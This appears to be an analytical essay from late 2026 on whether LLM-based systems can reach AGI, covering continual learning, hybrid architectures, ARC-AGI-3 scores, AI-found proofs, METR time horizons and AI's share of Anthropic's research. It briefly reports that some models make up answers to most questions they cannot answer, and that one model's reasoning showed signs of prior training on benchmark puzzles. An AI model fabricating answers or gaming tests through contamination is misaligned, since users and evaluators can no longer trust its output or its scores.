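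The amount of computation a task requires is a separate limit. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) found that frontier models fell to chance on the harder kinds of state tracking once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. Lee reran part of this test with a limit on output length. On one of the harder levels, Opus 5.5 solved 17 of 30 problems and ran out of tokens before answering the other 13. GPT-6 Sol solved only 1 of the same 30, although it rarely reached the limit, and a higher limit with more reasoning effort raised its score to only 4. So the token limit seems to explain most of Opus's failures on this level, but GPT-6 Sol lacked a reliable method. When the models could write and run a program instead, they solved 24 to 30 of the 30 problems on every level Lee tested.

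Written reasoning is an expensive way to do a task that a program can do easily. Lee estimated that Sonnet's reasoning cost 33 cents per document of 1,000 swaps. When the model only read each swap and a small piece of software did the tracking, the cost fell to 15 cents and the process was 13 times faster. Because the lines had a fixed format, a short program could do the reading too, and it finished the whole job in about a quarter of a millisecond.

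### Learning after release

None of these results shows how a model with frozen parameters can get better at its job over several months, the gap that Hassabis, Vinyals and Sutton all stress. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers now try to get around this limitation both inside and outside the network.

The simplest method is to put more of the past into the context window. This requires no change to the network, but performance often declines as the text grows. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, scored 95.8 on a standard long-text test at 4,000 tokens and 70.9 at 64,000. Larger models do better. Lee reports that GPT-6.1 Terra correctly answered about 95 percent of 150 questions about facts that changed during long conversations. But these questions test recall, and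 a model that can recall earlier text has not necessarily learned a skill from it.

A harness can use external memory to save notes and build a library of skills, such as small programs that solved earlier tasks. This kind of learning takes little compute, and people can inspect or delete the notes. But the model has to select what is worth saving and retrieve it at the right moment, and some knowledge, like what a driver learns through practice, is hard to put into a note.

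The third way is to change the parameters. Its main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the network already knew, because the same parameters serve many purposes. One family of remedies mixes old examples into the new training data. Another gives new tasks their own parts of the network. A third makes important parameters harder to change. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known version of this, adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

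(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of parameter i, θᵢ is its new value, Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A parameter that the old tasks hardly use can change with little penalty.

Experiments differ on how much a model forgets when it is trained further. Hou and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who continued pretraining models with up to 10 billion parameters on new text. They kept the loss of old abilities close to negligible by mixing in a small share of the original data and adjusting the learning rate. Luo and colleagues found that teaching models a series of new tasks harmed their knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and that between 1 and 7 billion parameters, larger models suffered more damage. Some of this damage may be less serious than it looks, because Zheng and colleagues found that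 part of the apparent forgetting was recoverable. They also found that freezing the lowest layers largely prevented it.

Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than training a model to imitate outside examples, probably because it changes the model's behaviour less. Researchers are also working on test-time training, which updates some of a model's parameters while it is in use.

These methods make continual learning look more like an engineering problem than a fundamental barrier, but none of the results that Hou and colleagues describe comes close to what an employee learns in the first year of a job. Tests on the TRACE benchmark, which the survey covers, also showed that training on a sequence of new tasks can erode a model's safety training along with its general ability. A lab tests a frozen model once before release. If every customer's copy kept learning, the results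 would gradually stop applying to the models in use.

### Designs that mix attention with recurrence

Another response to the limits of transformers is to bring back recurrent layers, which transformers had displaced. Recurrent layers use a fixed-size memory that can track a changing situation without storing the whole text, but they are poor at recalling exact details from far back. Attention does this well, so hybrid models combine the two.

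Not every recurrent layer helps with the swaps. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that S4 and Mamba, two popular designs, have the same limit as transformers on this kind of problem. A newer design, Gated DeltaNet, can avoid it. Its memory is a table of numbers S, which it updates at each token by

Sₜ = αₜ (I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜvₜᵀ

The vector k determines which part of the memory to change, v is the new content, α controls how much of the old memory remains, and β controls the strength of the change. Suppose the first two rows of S hold Ana's and Ben's rooms, α is 1, v is zero and k is (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2. If β is 2, the update swaps the two rows exactly, but if β is 1, it replaces both with their average, which erases the information about who is in which room. The original design kept β at or below 1, and a later extension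 allows values up to 2.

Petty and colleagues trained small models on tasks of this kind. Transformers did not fully learn the hardest level, even at the lengths they trained on. Models with Gated DeltaNet did, and those that allowed β up to 2 kept working at roughly ten times the training length. This advantage did not carry over to ordinary pretraining, where a 7-billion-parameter hybrid still performed at chance on that level.

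Olmo Hybrid, from the Allen Institute for AI, provides the cleanest comparison on normal text. Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3 7B's design with Gated DeltaNet. The hybrid reached the same score on a broad knowledge test with 49 percent fewer training tokens. On the long-text test at 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method of extending their context. With a different method, the hybrid scored 85.0. It did slightly worse than Olmo 3 on a few coding and mathematics tests. Hybrids may also need less written reasoning, since *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that they can solve some problems in fewer written steps.

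Several companies already use such designs. Merrill and colleagues list Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear and Nvidia's Nemotron-H, but note that the Qwen and Kimi models lack the extension that makes exact swaps possible. Qwen3.5-397B was one of the models that solved none of Lee's 1,000-swap documents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the designs of their best models secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol contains recurrent layers.

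### When a transformer stops being "current technology"

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether transformers will reach AGI, because they count different things as transformers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as "LLM + Harness" and often uses "LLM" for any large transformer-based model, including models that handle images or tool commands. Theorists who prove a limit on transformers usually mean the network alone, in a single pass.

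An AI that meets some agreed definition of AGI in 2029 might have a network with one attention layer for every three recurrent ones. It might also keep notes, run programs, and update some of its parameters every night from the day's work. All of these parts exist in some form in 2026, so a lab could fairly say that current technology was enough. A critic could reply that most of the layers are not attention layers, and that learning on the job was what had been missing.

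A strict rule would count only networks that use attention in every layer. That would exclude Qwen 3.5, which few people would call a break with the past. Counting anything assembled from known parts would make the claim that current technology suffices almost impossible to refute. Nightly training is the hardest case to classify. Genewein and colleagues include fixed parameters in their definition of the current approach, yet they also class continual learning as an evolution of it.

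Cui and colleagues point out that a harness that can run programs is Turing complete with any network inside it, so we can infer little about the transformer from the power of the whole system. It is more informative to ask how much the transformer contributes, which one can test by replacing it with a weaker network and measuring how much worse the system performs. In the room-swap task, performance may barely drop, because a short program can do all the tracking. Performance at choosing a good research question would depend almost entirely on the network, because nobody has a short program for that.

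## What recent tests and discoveries show about generality

A model that scores well on a test may have a general ability, or its developer may have trained it on thousands of similar questions, and outsiders often can't tell which. François Chollet, whose 2017 essay disputed the idea of an intelligence explosion, has spent years designing tests on which such training should not help. Leading models failed the newest one almost completely in March 2026, and by November one of them had a perfect score. That autumn, AI also settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These results refute several claims about what LLMs can't do, but other claims remain untested.

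### What Chollet's tests measure

In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", taking into account what a system already knows, how much experience it gets and how different the new tasks are. By this definition, a program that needs millions of games to master chess may be less intelligent than a child who learns to play passably in an afternoon. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, similarly defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans.

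Each puzzle in the first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. LLMs that only predict text did badly regardless of size, and still did in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Reasoning models made the first real progress in late 2024. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The best models now score 98.5 percent on the first test and almost 96 percent on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

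The Foundation believes that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. During one check, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of bare numbers and a prompt that did not mention ARC-AGI, yet its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours these tests assign to those numbers. A developer can also have a model invent puzzles of this type, solve them and check the answers, then train on millions of the results. Because of this, the Foundation designed the hidden part of its third test to differ from the published part.

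### How the games and the score work

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 short games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on cells. In the prompt, a model is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning or what the controls do. The player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game starts with an easy introductory level, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

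Anyone can play the 25 public games. The Foundation tests companies' models on 55 "semi-private" games, which those models reach over the internet, and keeps another 55 fully private for its yearly competition. Both hidden sets are harder than the public one.

ARC-AGI-3 uses human performance as its standard. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public played games they had never seen, and that the ARC Prize Foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The Foundation therefore describes the test as "100% solvable by humans", but a typical player does not finish every game. In the Foundation's data on the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent.

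The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the median human who completed a level took h actions and the AI took a, the AI's score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a ceiling slightly above 100 percent, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate. ARC Prize weights each level by its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. Suppose a game has five levels and people need 10 actions for each. An AI takes 10 actions on the first level, 20 on the second, 20 on the third and 40 on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0. The game score is

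(1×1 + 2×0.25 + 3×0.25 + 4×0.0625 + 5×0) / 15 ≈ 17%

Even with human efficiency on the first four levels, it would have scored only 67 percent. A low score can therefore mean that a system solved most levels inefficiently. A system can also score high while using a lot of computation, because only moves in the game count and it can reason for any length of time between them.

### From under 1 percent to a perfect score

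When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best of the leading models scored 0.37 percent on the semi-private games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The Foundation tested every model in a minimal harness, with the same short prompt and no tools. In April it changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median player, which raised the top launch score to only 0.5 percent.

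In May the Foundation examined 160 recordings of games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models usually noticed what a single action did but failed to turn that into a rule for the whole game. In one game, Opus saw early that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture. The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on the wrong rules. Sometimes a model won a level through a misunderstanding and then lost the next because it kept the same theory.

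Two months later, OpenAI argued that the harness had caused much of this trouble. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on one setting that kept the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarised old text instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much output as before. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent.

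GPT-6 Astra followed in September. On the semi-private games, it scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the provider adapter, which does much the same as OpenAI's two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 percent of levels and about half as many per level on average, but it does not specify the task set for this comparison. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100 percent with an adapter.

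| 2026 | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.4% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Two memory settings | Public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
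| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

### Whether the model or the harness deserves the credit

Both the models and the harnesses improved, and the table partly separates their effects. In the standard harness, OpenAI's models went from 0.4 to 62.7 percent on the semi-private games in about four months, so most of that gain must come from the models. The adapter added another 37 points to the same model's score.

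The adapter gives the model a memory. It only preserves what the model has already worked out, which a human player does without help, and it supplies no hints about the games. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every level of reasoning effort. Without it, the score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent. It seems fair to credit the model with what it remembers, as long as the claim is about a model with a memory and not the network alone.

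Other harnesses contribute more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 percent on the public games, up from 13 percent in the official harness. Part of the increase came from rerunning games that first scored below 80 and keeping the better score. But people came up with the main idea, which was to treat each game as a physicist would treat an unknown system.

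Such designs do not always transfer to other games. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one other game but left it at 0 on another. Chollet therefore accepts general settings that any customer can use and rejects harnesses made for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

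The Foundation's competition does allow purpose-built systems, and their results are the hardest to attribute to particular components. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, running an open model on a single processor for nine hours. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and no parameters changed in response to the test games. Frieder credits a combination of many design, training and efficiency choices rather than any single one.

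A good harness still needs a capable model. Astra played well partly because it invented a compact notation for each game, recording objects, rules and planned moves almost like algebra. The Foundation's results table lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October, at 2.8 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8 percent. The table does not state which harness they used, but they trail the leaders by more than 90 points, which is more than the adapter's largest gain for Astra on the semi-private games, about 80 points.

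It is harder to tell how much the leading models had practised. The public games had been available for months by September, and a lab could have generated many more like them. The Foundation's account of Astra does not cover its training. The semi-private games were designed to differ from the public ones, so practice on similar games would have helped only if it taught the fairly broad skill of working out an unfamiliar game. That skill is still narrower than the ability to learn anything a person can learn.

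### How the Foundation reads its own test

The Foundation now says that Astra has surpassed human-level action efficiency and is a step change. It had expected people to stay ahead on this measure, because even an AI that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. Instead, once leading models figured out how a game worked, they generally played it about as efficiently as people.

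It does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and the Foundation had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. These statements are consistent, but they fit awkwardly with some of the earlier publicity. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the Foundation had presented the benchmark as a warning of AGI's arrival. Chollet also said then that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, and by that standard there was a great deal of progress in 2026.

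Astra's learning efficiency looks less human when cost is included. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the Foundation paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted, before small bonuses. The price of AI has been falling quickly, so this gap may not matter for long, but a system that saves moves by spending far more on computation is efficient only in the number of moves it uses.

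Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027 and will target the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. Mathematics already offers some evidence about this gap.

### The open problems of autumn 2026

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the central open question about prime numbers since 1859. The hypothesis says that all zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, apart from a well-understood set. These zeros determine how regularly the primes are spread out. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. Alpöge wrote that he had found it "working with Claude" (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof*, 2026), so the achievement was joint, not an AI's alone.

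Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a full check that finished a day later without errors. A second, independently written checker also accepted every statement on which the result depends. Michael Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, still lacks full proofs in ordinary mathematical language for thirteen intermediate claims.

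Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of an enormous number of products, but the determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut. With 20 rows, a few thousand steps replace more than 10¹⁸ products. The result shows that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Theorists had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s. Lance Fortnow (November 2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called it the year's most important result in computational complexity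 so far.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem. An invariant subspace is one that a transformation maps into itself, as a rotation does with its axis. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must have an invariant subspace other than the trivial ones. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found a transformation that has only the trivial ones. Anthropic's five-page paper lists Claude as its author, and a formal version passed computer checks.

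Set problems fell too. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a collection of research-level questions with known answers, run by the research group Epoch AI. The best AI scored about 5 percent when it opened in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

### What the proofs show about originality

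It is no longer plausible that these systems only rearrange answers they have seen, because nobody had written down a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem for a model to retrieve. A paper's length doesn't indicate how original it is, but the five-page paper shows that AI mathematics need not consist of millions of lines that nobody can follow.

Some mathematicians think AI proofs lack a different kind of originality. Terence Tao, one of the most prominent, faults current AI proofs for lacking understanding, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Research*. Mathematicians value a famous proof largely for ideas they can use elsewhere, and a correct proof that is hard to understand may offer few of them. Dwarkesh Patel has argued that this matters less to an AI lab, which can use a training method without understanding it.

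People had also posed every one of these problems. The zeta function, the permanent and the idea of an invariant subspace already existed, and generations of experts had judged the questions worth answering. Hassabis told an audience at MIT that posing a problem like the Riemann hypothesis can be harder than proving it, and these results don't show whether AI systems can pose such problems.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

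A program can check whether a proof is valid, which suits reinforcement learning and also helps after training. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, it has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one in 3,000 attempts, and the checker picks out the valid ones. In a field without a checker, someone would have to find about three good answers among 3,000 that may all look plausible.

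The Foundation made a broader version of this argument in March, when it said reasoning models could automate a field only if they already had enough knowledge of it and an exact way to tell right answers from wrong ones. It said human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field in the same way. Astra's later success weakens the condition about knowledge, since the games were designed so that prior knowledge would help little. It does not weaken the condition about feedback, because even a player who does not know the goal at first moves to the next level on reaching it.

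The games and the proofs are less independent as evidence than they seem, because both involve tasks where success is unmistakable. They show that AI can search, plan and recover from mistakes under those conditions, but not how well it would choose a medical trial, run a school or decide which research programme to fund, where results may take years and people may still disagree about them.

### Guessing, physical work and long jobs

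A model with good judgement would decline questions it can't answer correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. The firm takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, answers 18 wrongly and declines 12, its share is 18 out of 30, or 60 percent.

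GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, makes up answers to 59 percent of the questions it can't answer, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Its earlier *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put the rate at 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon's rate suggests that developers can greatly reduce the problem if they choose to, so it is more a weakness of particular models than evidence of a limit on LLMs in general.

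There is much less evidence about physical work. ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based so that reflexes and motor control don't matter, and mathematics doesn't require a body. Success at either therefore doesn't show whether a system could learn to drive in a few hours, like the teenager in Yann LeCun's example, or learn to fold laundry in a stranger's home.

Another gap is how long the tasks last. Half of the human attempts at ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than seven and a half minutes, so the test measures learning over minutes, within one session. METR's longest time horizon for a public model is 27 hours of skilled human work, about three and a half working days. An employee builds up knowledge of colleagues, customers and past mistakes over years. Larger context windows and saved notes may eventually let models do this too, but a perfect score on a short game is weak evidence that they will.

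### Deriving relativity from what was known in 1911

Hassabis's Einstein Test would check for originality, which today's results don't cover, by having a model trained only on what was known in 1911 try to derive general relativity. Einstein completed that theory in 1915. In it, gravity is the curvature of space and time instead of a force acting across a distance.

The test is demanding but reasonable. By 1911, physicists had special relativity, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein had noticed that a person in free fall feels no weight, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted. A model would have most of the ideas and evidence behind general relativity, but would still need to connect them. This test is much easier than one that starts from texts before Newton, which Genewein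 and colleagues think a model would almost certainly fail.

Mercury's orbit even provides a partial check, since a program can test whether a candidate theory gives the 43 arcseconds. But other ideas could match that number, including the unseen planet near the Sun and the slight change to Newton's law that astronomers had proposed. Preferring curved space to a small correction to an equation requires judging which explanation is deeper, and no program can grade that judgment.

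The test is so far only a proposal, and running it fairly would be difficult. A single modern preface in a scanned book could give away the answer, and so could prompting the model to think about geometry. A failure would be ambiguous, because the surviving text from before 1912 is a small fraction of what current models train on, so the model might be undertrained rather than unable to form new concepts. A success without such hints would remove one of the strongest remaining reasons to think that LLMs depend on concepts people have already formed.

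### Which claims of a ceiling have failed

Contrary to earlier claims and expectations, LLM-based systems can adapt to unfamiliar short games with fixed rules if they can keep their own reasoning, and they don't need far more trial and error than people to do so. They have also solved a famous problem in mathematics, so the claim that they can't produce real breakthroughs there holds only if solving such a problem doesn't count as one.

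In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), Chollet made the well-known claim that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". The successes of 2026 are compatible with this claim because it covers only pretraining, and they came from models that reason before they act and that developers had trained much further with reinforcement learning. But these successes make a plateau in pretraining much less important.

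Nobody has yet properly tested whether these systems can form fundamentally new concepts, learn a job over months or acquire physical skills as quickly as people do. Some evidence exists on work without a clear measure of success, and it is less encouraging. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two research papers but did not fix the flaws in the studies' design. AI research includes work both with and without a clear measure of success, so how much of it AI already does, and what it leaves to people, matter more to the race than another perfect test score.

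## How much AI research is done by AI

By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at one leading lab and can run many experiments alone once a person sets the goal. It also finds good research ideas when a program can score the results. There is much weaker evidence that AI can choose what to work on, and people still mostly do that. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model it is measuring.

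### Writing code

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts lines in production that it can trace to Claude. This count probably understates Claude's share slightly, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Company leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, but they included scripts and experimental code.

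The share of lines doesn't measure how difficult they were to write. Anthropic also had a Claude model judge coding sessions, counting a session as a success if the agent clearly did the job without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76 percent in May, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. In one such case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation, and within about two hours it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. The company estimates that this would normally take two to three days. The success rate is an imperfect measure because a Claude model judged the sessions and engineers change what they delegate as they learn what the model can do.

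### Time horizons

METR measures coding ability from outside the labs. It times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time t that people needed. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

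where h is the time horizon and b controls how quickly success becomes less likely on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, a model with a 24-hour horizon would have an 80 percent chance on a six-hour task.

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not the time an agent takes, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

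By May 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

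The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the times humans took on the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, while the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be off if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, because their times would make those tasks look easier than they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

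Equal percentage increases in the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people half an hour. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

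Horizons on real work appear to be far shorter than those extrapolated from benchmark scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the two using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, Naam's extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's measured horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

This gap is unsurprising because METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scored, while much real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the code. METR's human testers also lack that background, so they take longer than a regular employee would. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' success dropped substantially when it scored the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. The trend is good evidence that models are improving fast at well-defined software work,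 but 27 hours is a poor estimate of how long a lab can leave an agent unsupervised.

### Running experiments

Anthropic tests each new Claude model on a small version of an experiment that AI researchers often run. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

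The possible speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is. The code a lab uses for its largest training runs has far less waste to remove, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. Google's AlphaEvolve, for example, made part of Gemini much faster but cut total training time by only 1 percent. Anthropic therefore puts less weight on the number than on how models compare with each other and with a person on the same task.

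AI has also become good at repeating other people's experiments. In a test called CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models scored about 20 percent in 2024 and close to the maximum 15 months later. In these tests, a person decides which experiments are worth running, and that choice matters more as experiments become easier to run.

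### Proposing ideas

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude-powered agents came up with the experiments too. They worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lowest expected result, or floor, was how well the weak supervisor did on its own. The ceiling was how well the strong model did when researchers trained it on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap that a method closed:

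share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week. The AI agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. They recovered 97 percent of the gap after a combined 800 hours of work, which used about $18,000 of compute. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, the humans' result would be 64.6 and the agents' would be 79.4.

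If the two researchers worked 40-hour weeks, the agents had an advantage of ten times as many hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, which is a serious weakness because a method that only works on small models may have exploited something peculiar to them.

The agents also had a score to improve, so they could test ideas one after another and build on whatever did best. A researcher has no such score when they suspect that a model is deceptive in some way nobody has described.

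### Choosing directions

Anthropic tested the research judgement of Claude models using sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed the models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51 percent of the 129 comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64 percent.

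Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher had made a poor choice, so many sensible alternatives would have looked better. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

The two results together suggest how far Claude is from replacing the researcher. Suppose every decision resembles one of the two sets. A model that wins 64 percent of the time when the human errs and 20 percent when the human does well would win half of all decisions only if the human erred in 68 percent of them:

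0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50

Anthropic's researchers presumably do better than that. But the calculation counts every win equally, and avoiding a detour that wastes a day may outweigh several slightly worse steps, so Claude might already be valuable as a second opinion for a stuck researcher. Comparing models on the same moments is also fair, and by that measure Claude's judgement improved.

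In November METR published its own tests of judgement, with less encouraging results. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so Marina Favaro and Jack Clark may still be right that AI acquires judgement late.

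### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's model research and development, meaning that it can do most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise (ABC News, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, 2026). The estimate uses a six-level scale devised by the research group Epoch AI (吕, *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, Yicai, 2026).

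| Level | Who does the work | Share at Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | People, with little or no help from AI | Under 10% |
| AL3 | AI does large parts under close human direction | About two thirds |
| AL4 | AI leads and people supervise | 26% |
| AL5 | AI works fully autonomously | None |

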